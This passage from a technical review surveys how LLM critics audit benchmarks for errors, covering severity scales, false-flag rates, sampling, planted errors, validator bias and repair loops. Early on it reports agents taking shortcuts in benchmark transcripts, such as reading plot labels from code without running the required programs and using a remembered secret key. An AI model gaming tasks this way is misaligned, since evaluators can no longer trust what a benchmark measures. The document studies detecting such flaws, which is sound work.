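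The meaning of "major" also changes. When the second phase flags a possible error in the organisers' own solution, a later prompt defines major and minor by how much repair is needed. A major flaw needs a new argument, while a minor one needs only local edits, even if it is a calculation mistake.

### A scale from 0 to 3 for agentic benchmarks

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used a shorter scale. They examined benchmarks that test agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line. An LLM "scanner" reads the transcript of an attempt and looks for one of four flaws: access to the answer, broken tools, an ambiguous answer format, or an answer that is easy to guess.

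| Score | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence | No sign of a violation |
| 1 | Potential | Ambiguous signs, inconclusive evidence |
| 2 | Clear | A clear violation that does not seem to affect validity directly |
| 3 | Impactful | A clear violation that changes whether attempts pass or fail |

The step from 2 to 3 separates flaws that don't distort the results from flaws that do. The five-level scale lacks this distinction. In one CORE-Bench task, an agent had to run a series of programs and report the labels in the resulting plot. The agent read the labels from the plotting code without running the programs. A human grader and the Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanner both graded this a 3.

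The step from 1 to 2 instead measures how strong the evidence is. A 1 can reflect doubt about what happened or about whether it broke the rules. In a cybersecurity task, an agent used a secret key that it apparently remembered from training. The human grader and both scanners gave a 1 because, although it was clear what had happened, it was unclear whether using public knowledge broke the rules.

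The top grade also depends on the particular attempt. In another cybersecurity task, the instructions for sending a stolen file were ambiguous. The agent tried one reading, reconsidered, tried the other and passed, and the human grader gave a 1. If the agent had stopped after its first try and failed, the grader could have given the same ambiguity a 3. An auditor would need to look at several attempts to grade the task itself.

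Mohl and colleagues measured agreement between scanners and people with quadratic-weighted kappa. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance, and it penalises a gap of three grades nine times as heavily as a gap of one.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4, development set | GPT-5.4, test set | Sonnet 4.6, development set | Sonnet 4.6, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
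| Ambiguous answer format | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Guessable answer | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Broken tools | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Agreement was higher on the test set in seven of eight comparisons, which is surprising because the team had tuned the scanners on the development set. One possible reason is that the scanners' output influenced the human graders, who could see it only for the test set. The two sets also came from partly different benchmarks, and the test sample deliberately included many flagged transcripts. The test figures are therefore probably optimistic.

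Human graders usually gave ambiguous cases a 1, while scanners often graded them higher. The team counted a grade of 2 or more as a flag when it measured detection, so a scanner that gives an ambiguous case a 2 instead of a 1 raises a flag that the human grader would not have raised.

### Confidence, damage and repair

These scales mix three separate judgements: how sure the critic is that the error exists, how much harm it would do if real, and how much work it would take to fix. Three invented errors in the organisers' own text show why the difference matters.

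| Error | Confidence | Damage | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least" for "at most", where the solution makes the intended word plain | High | The correct answer changes | One word |
| A garbled sentence in the story around a question, with every number and condition intact | High | None | Someone has to rewrite the sentence |
| A solution that seems to use a condition missing from the question | Moderate | The answer key may be wrong for the question as printed | Unknown until someone works out what the organisers meant |

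The scales above would grade them roughly as follows:

| Error | *CombiGraph-Vis* critics | 0-to-3 scale | Second phase, by scope of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misprint that changes the answer | 4 | 3 | Minor |
| Garbled sentence | 1 or 2 | 2 | Minor |
| Probable but unproven flaw | At most 2 | 1 | Minor |

The critics can give the same score to the harmless sentence and the possibly fatal flaw. The 0-to-3 scale ranks the flaw below the sentence because the evidence for the flaw is weaker. Under the repair-based definition, all three, including the misprint, are minor. The misprint needs one local edit, and the model is instructed to classify as fixable any error it cannot prove.

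In BenchGuard, by Tu and colleagues, the auditor grades a defect's severity separately from its confidence, which is the estimated probability that the defect is real. Severity depends on the effect on scoring: "critical" means the task is impossible or fundamentally broken, "high" means valid solutions are scored incorrectly, "medium" means some valid approaches are scored incorrectly, and "low" means the problem is minor or an edge case. An unproven flaw could therefore have high severity and moderate confidence, while a garbled sentence could have low severity and high confidence.

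Using two labels also makes it easier to decide where to start. The auditor checked 200 tasks from ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, and reported 114 likely findings in 45 of them. Only 26 of those findings, in ten tasks, were high in severity.

The auditor labels a finding "confirmed" if its own confidence estimate is at least 0.8, even though nobody else has confirmed it, and Tu and colleagues warn that neither label is calibrated. The auditor also suppresses findings below 0.3, however severe they would be, so reviewers never see a finding that has a one-in-four chance of making a task impossible.

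### Grading an error by its effect on scores

Wang and colleagues' three grades depend on whether most of five competent developers, given the task without its tests, would write a solution that passes them. The auditor answers this by imagining the developers' attempts. A grade of 0 means the task is fair, a 1 means a developer could resolve the gap between the instructions and the tests with deliberate work, and a 2 means expertise would not help. A very hard task with clear instructions gets a 0, which keeps the auditor from treating difficulty as a defect.

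The grades were not stable, even though they were tied to scoring. When the auditor could read transcripts of agents' attempts as well as the task files, it found new major issues. On average, only 53% of the issues it rated major with the transcripts were also rated major from the task files alone. The auditor gave its top grade to 25.7% of 34,285 tasks and its middle grade to 15.1%. Reviewers confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major issues and 63% of 30 minor ones, a difference small enough to be chance. They checked whether the issues were real, so their results provide little evidence about whether the major ones did more harm.

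People find fine grades difficult too. In *BenchBench* (2026), a study of automatically generated benchmarks, two raters scored items from 1 to 5 on qualities such as ambiguity and the correctness of the key. They agreed so poorly that the study relied on a yes-or-no label for fatal flaws instead. The raters gave the same label to 97.3% of 146 items, but that figure is misleading because fatal flaws were rare. Five items got a fatal-flaw label from at least one rater, and the percentage implies that only one of them got it from both.

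LLM auditors also disagree on yes-or-no flags, so using fewer grades does not remove disagreement. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared three cheaper models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.55 to 0.77 on ordinary kappa, which also corrects for chance. A more concrete question does, however, give reviewers something they can check.

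Two criteria are concrete enough for grading errors in a benchmark: whether the error changes the correct answer to the question as printed, and whether it changes which responses the scoring program marks as right. In the subsets item, writing "at least two elements" changes the correct answer from 22 to 57, so a program with 22 as its key rejects the right answer. A false step in a proof that still ends in 22 changes no marks, although it could be rated major on the general CombiGraph-Vis scale. If developers also use the solutions to train models, they need to grade them separately.

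Auditors can partly test the answer to the second question. Once someone has proposed a correction, a program can rescore stored responses from many models and count the marks that change. A count of zero does not prove the error is harmless, because every model tested so far may have failed the benchmark question for other reasons.

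## How many flags are false, and how to measure it

Some flags fall on questions that contain no error, however carefully the flags are graded. The share of false flags depends heavily on the base rate, the fraction of the benchmark's questions that contain errors.

### Precision at different base rates

Suppose 50 of 1,000 items contain a real error. An audit with 78% recall finds 39 of them. If it also flags 2.8% of the 950 sound items, it adds about 27 false positives, and its precision is 59%. A two-out-of-three vote produces roughly these rates when a single run has 70% recall and a 10% false-flag rate. If the false-flag rate is still 10% after the vote, the audit adds 95 false positives and its precision drops to 29%.

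For a base rate b, a recall r and a false-flag rate f, the general formula is:

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

With recall fixed at 0.78, precision falls quickly as the benchmark gets cleaner:

| Base rate | Precision if f = 2.8% | Precision if f = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 66% |
| 10% | 76% | 46% |
| 5% | 59% | 29% |
| 2% | 36% | 14% |
| 1% | 22% | 7% |

Correct flags outnumber false ones only if the share of questions with errors is above f / (r + f), where r is the fraction of flawed questions that get flagged and f is the fraction of sound questions that get flagged. This threshold is 3.5% at the lower false-flag rate and 11.4% at the higher one.

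A second audit of the same benchmark will therefore have lower precision than the first. If the makers repair the 39 errors the first audit found, 11 remain. At a false-flag rate of 2.8%, a new audit would find about nine of them and flag 28 sound items, for a precision of 24%. The real figure would probably be lower, because the critics have already missed these 11 errors and would be misled by many of the same items again.

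Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in proofreading. In *CLFEC*, they planted errors in Chinese professional texts, asked models to correct them, and found that precision was lower when the text had fewer errors. For GLM-4.7 with a search tool, 72% of corrections were right in paragraphs with both language errors and a factual error, 64% in paragraphs with only language errors, and 53% in paragraphs with only a factual error. Recall rose from 66% to 78% across the same groups, so weaker detection does not explain the drop in precision. The groups also differed in the kind of error, so the number of errors may not be the whole cause.

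Using several critics adds false flags when any one of them can flag an item. If three critics each independently flag 2.8% of sound items, the combined rate is 1 − 0.972³, or about 8.2%. In the example, that means 78 false positives instead of 27. Specialised critics may not raise recall, since each error may be visible to only one of them. If recall stays at 0.78, precision is 33%. To keep the combined rate at 2.8%, each critic would have to flag fewer than 1% of sound items.

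### Where false flags come from

*CombiGraph-Vis* reports a "high false positive rate" in its first phase but gives no number. It names some causes, and work on other kinds of text identifies others.

One cause is the brevity of the official solutions, since a critic can mistake a skipped routine step for a gap in the argument.

The paper also lists parsing artefacts and translation slips, but whether these are false positives depends on the purpose of the audit. If the parser has turned a binomial coefficient into a fraction, the stored item is wrong, and anyone cleaning the dataset would want it flagged. *CombiGraph-Vis* groups such cases with misread solutions because neither is an error in the original source. Its high false-positive rate may therefore include many useful flags.

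An artefact causes a plainly false flag when it exists only in the copy that the critic reads. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, saw this in a public tool that reviews scientific papers. They used an LLM to sort the 283 comments that users had voted down:

| Probable reason for the downvote | Share |
|---|---|
| The comment described a problem that did not exist | 38.5% |
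| The comment was correct, but the author dismissed it | 22.3% |
| The problem was trivial | 17.3% |
| The comment demanded an unreasonable amount of detail | 15.2% |
| The tool had extracted the text badly | 6.4% |

These are shares of complaints, not of all comments. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so the tool's overall rate of false alarms is unknown.

Models also misread images. CombiGraph-Vis treats these misreadings as one of the three main classes in its second phase, even though the aggregator should already have discarded most of them.

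Finally, a critic may report nonexistent errors because the prompt asks for errors. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) tested six models on 123 short passages, each with three to seven known language errors. Some prompts included an error count, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. When the stated count rose by four, the two GPT and two Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors on average. The number reported by the two Gemini models hardly changed, but it was too low under every prompt.

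GPT-4o found one of the four errors in a passage when the prompt did not specify how many there were. When told there were six, it reported the same error and five false ones, including four nonexistent stray spaces.

Telling the models only that errors existed had a much smaller effect. Compared with a neutral question, it added about 0.6 reported errors for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and made no statistically significant difference for the other four models. But every passage did contain errors, so the experiment does not show what happens when models are told that a clean text contains errors, as a fault-finding prompt implies for most benchmark items.

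Asking for more than a verdict can have a similar effect. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models had to judge whether a program met its requirements, justify the judgement and propose a fix. They often rejected correct programs but accepted comparatively few faulty ones. An auditor could avoid some false flags by asking for repairs in a separate step, after the critics have decided whether an error exists.

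### Checking a sample of the flags

Auditors can estimate precision by having an expert check a random sample of flagged items. Ideally, the expert should work on each item before reading the critic's argument, to avoid anchoring on it.

In the first stage of the MedCalc-Bench audit, the check was too small to measure the share of false flags precisely. Ye and colleagues had 279 flagged items, and a physician reviewed seven of them and confirmed all seven. The Wilson interval is a standard confidence interval for proportions that also works with small samples. When every check succeeds, its lower bound is n / (n + 1.96²). For seven out of seven, this gives 7 / 10.84, or about 65%, so the result is compatible with as many as 99 false flags among the 279.

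Even that bound assumes a random sample. The physician chose the seven cases and read the critic's explanation before judging, so the interval understates the uncertainty. With a random sample, 35 confirmations in a row would put the lower bound at 90%, and 73 would put it at 95%.

Most real samples contain some false flags. If experts confirm 30 of 50 randomly chosen flags, the confidence interval for precision runs from 46% to 72%. If they confirm 120 of 200, it runs from 53% to 67%. A sample of 50 is therefore large enough to distinguish a poor audit from a very good one, but too small to rank two audits whose precision differs by ten percentage points.

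Experts cannot always tell whether a flag is correct, and the precision estimate depends on how unresolved flags are counted. The automated verifier that Berriche and colleagues used, for instance, marked 9.1% of the flags it checked as uncertain. Dropping uncertain flags would give a higher precision than counting them as false, so a report should give both figures.

### Looking for missed errors

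Measuring recall takes far more work, because errors are rare among the items that the audit passed. In the example with 50 errors, only 11 of the 934 passed items are faulty.

A random sample of 100 passed items would contain no errors about 29% of the time. If the sample contains exactly one error, the best estimate is that the audit missed about nine errors, which puts recall at 81%. But the 95% interval for the error rate among passed items is 0.2% to 5.4%, or about two to 51 missed errors, so recall could be anywhere between 43% and 96%.

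The records of the vote can make this search more efficient. With 70% recall in each independent run, most missed errors are ones that a single run noticed and the vote discarded. If each run also falsely flags 10% of sound items, the passed items divide as follows:

| Runs that flagged the item | Items | Real errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 240 | 9.5 |
| None | about 694 | 1.4 |

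Reviewers who concentrate on the first group will find most of the missed errors. They still need to sample the second group, because this calculation assumes that all errors are equally easy to detect, and an error that is hard for the model to detect will usually get no flag in any run.

Auditors can divide the items into groups, sample at random within each group, and combine the results by weighting each one by its group's size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* for a related problem, estimating a model's accuracy from a partial check. Because the sampling is random, the estimate remains valid even if the grouping is based on a poor signal, such as a model's badly calibrated confidence. A good signal only makes the estimate more precise.

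The accuracy of the estimate also depends on how the checks are divided among the groups. Choi and colleagues simulated checks of GPT-5.5's answers to a set of MMLU-Pro questions with 200 human labels. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they checked equal numbers from every confidence group. It fell to 2.46 when they sampled in proportion to each group's size, because the largest groups contributed most to the result. For the table above, their variance formula implies that about 60% of the checks should go to the items that one run flagged. These items make up only a quarter of the passed items but account for nearly all the variation.

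Reviewers should not know which items the audit flagged. If they receive only flagged items, they may begin to expect an error in each one, so the set should also include unflagged items, as *From Small to Large* did.

### Planting errors

Auditors can also insert errors into items they believe are sound and count how many the critics find. They can create as many test cases as they want this way, and they know where each error is.

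Nguyen and colleagues did this with scientific papers. A program picked out equations, claims, proofs and descriptions of experiments. Gemini 3 Flash altered some of them and explained why each change was an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then removed changes that looked like typos or were harmless. A planted error counted as found only if the reviewing system quoted the altered passage and an LLM judge decided that the system's explanation identified the same error.

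The best configuration, a step-by-step reviewing system running on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the errors planted in 24 papers. It found 85.2% of the errors in experimental design or analysis and 83.3% of the false claims, but only 47.3% of the small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign or a wrong subscript. When a parser misreads mathematics, the errors it introduces into a benchmark most resemble these small changes to formulas, so 71.6% may be too optimistic for an audit looking for parser errors.

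Together, six models found 83.3% of the errors, but an auditor who pooled their reports would also collect the false flags of all six.

Some of the planted errors were not real errors. The team checked 40 of them, ten from each category, and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. If those shares held for the whole set, recall on valid errors would range from 66%, if the system had flagged all the doubtful ones, to 87%, if it had flagged none. Bad test cases may also explain part of the weak result on formulas, since changed numbers were among the kinds of planted error most often in doubt.

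Planted errors can also differ from natural ones. Kai and colleagues asked two annotators whether errors looked natural or artificial. Both called 71.5% of the planted errors natural, compared with 89.5% and 79.5% of the errors from real texts. An LLM that generates errors may tend to produce the kinds that other LLMs detect easily, which would inflate recall. A useful test for an olympiad benchmark would need subtle errors, such as a solution that omits the empty set, as well as swapped words and altered answer keys.

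### Apparent false positives that are real errors

A planted-error test measures recall, but it can give a badly wrong estimate of precision. A critic that flags something other than the planted error may have found a real error that was already there.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026) examined such cases in *Eval-Pair Matrix*. They changed one fact in the passages supporting the questions, for instance turning a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games into a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages. The same three models then checked every answer against the original passages and flagged any factual error.

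An automatic label recorded whether each answer had adopted the planted claim. By that label, 209 of the 1,348 flags were false positives, which implies a precision of 84%. A human reviewer examined 25 of these apparent false positives and confirmed none of them as false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different real error, in two the automatic label was wrong, and one remained unclear. In one of the 22, the answer avoided the planted claim about the US securities regulator but credited the regulator with accounting rules that another body had issued.

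Finding no false alarms in 25 cases still leaves an upper 95% limit of 3/25, or 12%, by the usual rule of thumb. The reviewer also worked alone and drew the cases from selected kinds of answers, so Selvam and Ghosh present the result as an explanation of the apparent false positives, not as an estimate of how common false alarms are. The judges also had the correct source in front of them, which a critic of a mathematical solution usually does not.

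The same problem affects benchmark audits that use an older list of corrections as the standard. In the MMLU audit by Yue and Vance, counting only the wrong keys that earlier reviewers had corrected would have given a precision of 49% instead of 91%.

### Models that approve too much

The evidence so far concerns critics that flag too many items, but a model asked whether something is correct can also approve nearly everything. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) call this agreeableness bias in *Beyond Consensus*.

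The study examined feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen LLMs wrote the feedback, and the same 14 labelled each comment valid or invalid. People checked all the comments from six of the models. Nobody had labelled the comments from five of those six before, and checking them took about 200 hours.

Most validators accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. This failure to reject invalid comments was hard to see in their overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A validator that approved every comment would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

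A majority vote did not help. It caught 19.2% of the invalid comments, since most validators made the same mistake. Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 validators call it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. At a base rate of 7.5%, the precision formula implies that only about 36% of its rejections were correct. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 validators, so no voting threshold could have caught them.

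The strictest validator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but also 16.2% of the valid ones, which implies a precision of about 21%. Newer models may do better.

A critic's approval can therefore be weak evidence in a benchmark audit. Suppose a critic approves 96% of sound items and 75% of faulty ones, and 5% of the items are faulty. Among the items it approves, 3.9% are still faulty, which is only slightly below 5%, so it would be wrong to describe those items as verified. A rejection is more informative because it raises the chance of an error from 5% to 25%, but there are still three false flags for every correct one.

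A prompt that asks for a specific error and a quotation makes the model less likely to agree by default. It may also lead the model to report faults that don't exist, as the code reviewers did when they had to propose fixes. The direction of the bias depends on the task, the model and the wording, so auditors need to test their own prompt on both sound and faulty items.

### Correcting for a biased judge

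If auditors know how a judge errs, they can correct its totals. Let g be the share of sound items, v the share of sound items that the judge approves, and w the share of faulty items that it approves. The overall approval rate is then:

P = g·v + (1 − g)·w

Solving for the share of sound items gives g = (P − w) / (v − w). If the judge from the last example approves 94% of a benchmark's items, then g = (0.94 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or about 90.5%. The base rate of flawed items is therefore about 9.5%, even though the judge rejected only 6% of the items.

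Jain and colleagues fitted this equation to all 14 generators and 14 validators at once, using human labels for some of the generators to anchor the estimates. They then recorded the largest gap between the estimated and true shares of valid comments among the generators left out of the calibration.

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single validator | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, after repairs to missing verdicts | 4.8 |
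| Minority veto of four, after the same repairs | 2.8 |
| Regression with no human-labelled sets | 15.8 |
| Regression with five human-labelled sets | 1.2 |

The regression needs human labels to correct for the validators' overly positive judgments. With one labelled set, it did about as well as the veto, which also needs labelled data to choose the threshold of four. When the team calibrated on five sets, only one remained for each test, so the 1.2 is an average over very few cases. The regression also assumes that a validator's error rates are the same for every generator.

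More importantly for an audit, the regression estimates how many items are faulty but doesn't identify which ones. It can still help auditors decide whether a benchmark deserves a full review.

The correction also magnifies errors. In the example, the two approval rates differ by 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the overall approval rate shifts the estimate by almost five points. Choi and colleagues show that running the judge on more items cannot remove the uncertainty from estimating its error rates on a small labelled set.

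In the same study, eight models judged each other's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, which made 56 pairs. Calibrating the judge would have taken fewer human labels than directly checking a random sample of answers in only six of those pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, but approving every answer would have scored almost as well because GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly. Calibrating that judge would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct check. Auditors who only want to know a benchmark's base rate of errors will therefore often do better to have experts check a random sample of its items.

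## How a second pass separates real errors from false alarms

A flagged item may contain an error from the original exam, an error that the dataset's makers introduced, or no error. The second phase of the CombiGraph-Vis audit traces each flag to a cause and, in most cases, edits the item automatically. Its prompts include the Persian text from the competition's website, which the first-phase prompts lacked, and they require stronger evidence before a model may attribute an error to the source.

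### Tracing a flag to its cause

A model called the issue detector examines each flagged item in three separate runs of the same prompt. It compares the website's Persian text, the Persian text that the parser extracted from the exam PDF, and the English translation. If the two Persian texts agree and the English differs, the error probably arose in translation. If the parser's text already differs from the website's, the parser is the likelier cause. The detector must list every issue it finds and assign each to one of eight causes:

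| Cause | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled equation | The parser turns a binomial coefficient into a fraction | Automatic repair |
| Reversed order | Answer choices appear in the wrong order | Automatic repair |
| Outdated remark about the answer | The solution says the answer is not among the choices, but an annotator has since added it | Automatic repair |
| Wrong guess | The source printed "?" and an annotator entered the wrong answer | Automatic change to the answer key |
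| Missing image | The text mentions a figure that the item lacks | Human review |
| Misread image | The texts agree, but a model misunderstood the figure | Human review |
| Error in the original source | The official solution contains a provable mistake | Closer examination |
| No discernible error | The first phase raised a false alarm | No change |

The detectors reread the whole item, so they can recover errors that the first-phase vote discarded. In the subsets item from the earlier sections, only one run flagged the fraction 6/2, so the vote discarded that finding. But the item still reached the second phase because of its mistranslation, and the website's text shows the correct coefficient.

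The pseudocode in *CombiGraph-Vis* passes the first-phase findings and the recorded answer to the detector, but the printed prompt has no placeholder for either. Without the recorded answer, the detector cannot detect that the database lists 32 where the solution gives 22. The stage that merges the reports does receive the recorded answer.

### Blaming the pipeline before the source

The prompts require the model to consider errors in the team's own parsing and translation first, then small flaws in the official solution, and only as a last resort errors in the official question or answer. If the English text differs from the website's Persian text, the detector must call this a pipeline error and stop. It may look for mistakes in the Persian mathematics only after confirming that the translation is faithful.

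The detector must give a proof or a counterexample before it can attribute an error to the source. A vague sentence or an unproven claim in the source isn't enough. This requirement should remove many of the false alarms that come from short official solutions, since a critic that has only found an unexplained step has no counterexample.

The order in which the detector considers possible errors can also hide some of them. If an item has both a mistranslated word and a mistake in the official solution, the detector should stop at the mistranslation, although the same prompt asks for every issue. The merging stage has a rule for such combinations, but the rule only helps if a detector has reported both errors.

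### Merging the reports without a vote

The first phase kept only findings that most runs supported. The second-phase aggregator instead collects every distinct issue from the three reports and gives each the highest severity that any report assigned. One report of a source error is enough to send the item to the closer examination, unless another report attributes the same discrepancy to the pipeline, in which case the pipeline explanation takes precedence.

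This stage therefore removes a false alarm only if all three detectors clear the item, but this rule also keeps real errors that only one detector finds.

This tradeoff makes sense for suspected source errors because another check follows. It is riskier for suspected pipeline errors, where one mistaken report can lead directly to an unnecessary edit.

### Expanding a terse solution

For a suspected source error, a model given another prompt expands the official solution into a complete proof before judging it. The model marks each claim as confirmed, plausible but uncertain, or provably wrong. When unsure, it must assume the claim is correct and try to justify it. This is meant to reduce false alarms caused by steps the official solution skips.

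For example, an official solution to the subsets question might consist only of "1 + 6 + 15 = 22". A critic could object that the solution doesn't explain the 1. Once the model writes out that there is one empty set, six sets with one element and 15 pairs, the objection no longer applies.

A further call uses the expanded proof to decide whether to send the item to human review. It should do so only if the official argument has a major flaw that small edits cannot fix. Its prompt describes downgrading supposed source errors as "a primary goal", so this branch favours the source both when it expands the solution and when it reaches a verdict.

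The main drawback of these stages is that they cannot detect a wrong official answer. The model must treat any answer stated on the website as true, so if the proof reaches a different value, the model must look for the mistake in the proof.

Suppose the organisers forgot the empty set and published 21 as the answer, and a critic flagged the item for some other reason. The expansion could prove that the solution omits a case. But the planner is not allowed to change the published answer, and the validator must reject a corrected proof that reaches 22. A proof can determine the answer only where the source printed "?" or was otherwise ambiguous.

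Trusting the official answer is easier to defend for a national competition, where contestants have a reason to dispute mistakes, than for a benchmark like Humanity's Last Exam, where many recorded answers were wrong.

### The repair loop

Items that do not go to a person enter a loop of planning, fixing and validating:

1. A planner writes a list of minimal edits, one or more for each issue in the report.
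2. A fixer rewrites the fields named in the plan and leaves the others alone.
3. A validator compares the old and new versions and approves or rejects the result.
4. After a rejection, the planner revises the plan, the fixer applies it, and the count of approvals returns to zero.
5. The loop stops after five approvals in a row, or after 20 rounds.

False alarms also go through the loop, with a plan to change nothing. Clearing one takes at least 11 model calls: three detectors, an aggregator, a planner, a fixer and five validations.

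The planner may correct symbols or rewrite a sentence or two, but it may not restructure a solution or remove an image. It must never change the question to justify a mistake in the solution. It may change the answer key only when an annotator guessed an answer that was unclear in the source.

The rule about the answer key does not allow some obvious corrections. If the website clearly states 22 and an annotator typed 32 by mistake, the wrong key is not a guess, so none of the listed causes applies. One example in the planner's prompt corrects a wrong option without mentioning this restriction, so a model might make the change anyway, and the validator would then have to reject it.

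Human reviewers receive items whose images are missing or misread and items whose official argument has major flaws. The planner must also recommend human review when its rules conflict, but no step in the pseudocode acts on this recommendation.

The pseudocode also returns an edited item after 20 rounds even if the validator never approved it five times in a row. If the validator rejects the version in round 20, the fixer makes one more edit, and the program returns the new version unchecked. The team's actual code may handle these cases differently. *CombiGraph-Vis* does not report how many flags the second phase cleared, how many items it repaired or how many it sent to people, so the phase's effect on precision is unknown.

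### What five approvals show

Five consecutive approvals show only that the validator's verdict is stable, because nothing changes between them. Like repeated critic runs, they guard against a single approval given by chance, but not against a mistake the validator makes consistently.

The number of attempts matters as well, because a rejected edit gets another chance. The table shows how often a bad edit would pass if the verdicts were independent and each new version were as bad as the last:

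| Chance that one round approves a bad edit | Five approvals in the first five rounds | Five in a row within 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 3% | 25% |
| 90% | 59% | 99% |

The rule works well against edits that the validator usually rejects. It offers almost no protection against those it usually approves.

The validator also cannot easily correct a false diagnosis. Its prompt presents the issue report as ground truth and tells it to check whether the edit resolves the reported problems. If a detector mistook a correct formula for a mistranslation, the validator could approve a harmful edit five times because the edit resolves the reported problem.

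The paper doesn't say which models fill these roles. If one model both makes and reviews the edits, it may reject good edits along with bad ones. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested self-review on 100 olympiad problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of them, but rejected 18 of those correct solutions when it reviewed its own work. A reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected only one.

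Gemini kept its answer after 15 of those 18 false rejections and changed it to a wrong one after the other three. Self-review caught more mistakes than the other reviewer, 41 of 48 compared with 27, although some of the other reviewer's responses were unreadable and counted as approvals. The pilot tested only one model's solutions, but it suggests that a same-model validator could harm a benchmark by forcing unnecessary edits as well as by approving bad ones. In the CombiGraph-Vis loop, every false rejection triggers a new edit.

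### Testing each alleged error separately

A second pass can also check one alleged error at a time. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built OSVerify, which does this for mathematical proofs. They expected checking a specific alleged error to be easier than searching a whole proof for mistakes.

OSVerify first looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then divides the text into parts and searches each one. In the main experiments, it split the text at most twice, which gives up to seven overlapping pieces to search. A validator then receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error, and labels the error "not real", "minor" or "substantial". It repeats this 16 times for each proposed error. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" labels that any proposed error received, and OSVerify rejects the solution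 if this score reaches a threshold.

Nie and colleagues treat the rejection of a valid proof as the worse mistake because valid proofs of hard problems are rare. They therefore fix the share of valid proofs that the system may reject and try to catch as many invalid ones as possible within that limit. In the terms of an audit, they limit the false-flag rate and maximise recall. The table shows recall with gpt-oss-120b when at most 5% of valid proofs may be rejected:

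| Test set | Vote on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The baseline was a vote over 16 verdicts on the whole proof. Increasing the number to 64 did not help on Putnam100 or FirstProof-Eval, so OSVerify's advantage there does not come simply from collecting more verdicts. A rule that rejected a proof after a single negative verdict did even worse, exceeding even a 10% limit on false rejections on both sets.

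Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds for these results on the test sets themselves, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. In a stricter test, they set the threshold using 100 valid proofs of other Putnam problems. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs (78%) and 2 of 50 valid ones (4%). The vote on whole proofs rejected no proofs, because no possible score could reach the calibrated threshold.

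The team also used OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed mistakes it found in all 11, although the main conclusions still held after correction. The experiment did not measure how many false alarms OSVerify raised.

The CombiGraph-Vis detectors look for every typo and notational slip, and the loop then tries to fix them all. OSVerify's validator can instead label a real slip "minor" and still pass the proof. A benchmark audit could use the same three labels to keep harmless findings out of the count of faulty items while still sending them to an editor.

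### Critiques that carry a witness

The counterexample that CombiGraph-Vis requires for source errors can be required of every accusation. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call such evidence a witness: something that proves the error and that a judge can check by reading only a small part of the answer. The type of witness depends on the accusation:

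- If the critic says that the answer is wrong, it can give a counterexample, a failed test or an internal contradiction.
- If it says that the question is ill-posed, it can give two incompatible readings, contradictory conditions or an undefined term on which the answer depends.
- If it says that the answer is too obscure to verify, it must point to the missing step or definition.

For the subsets question with the wrong answer 21, the witness is the empty set, which has at most two elements but is missing from the solution's count. A judge can confirm this without solving the rest of the problem.

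Expert annotators labeled the proofs in Hard2Verify, but when Nie and colleagues re-examined the labels, they found that five of the 42 proofs marked valid were invalid. A human expert confirmed these errors. One of the five proofs claimed that if a rectangle is cut into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner, then every cut runs all the way across. This is false for a square whose top half is undivided and whose bottom half is split into two smaller squares, because the vertical cut stops halfway up.

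Marro and colleagues rank models without an answer key. Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions, then answered and criticised each other's work. When a model objected to an answer, the two models could debate before the uninvolved models judged the objection. Unanimous verdicts were final, and people decided the other cases. The judges upheld 566 of roughly 620 claims that an answer was wrong, rejected ten and passed 44 to people. The judges had to reject an objection that identified the wrong mistake, even if the answer contained another one.

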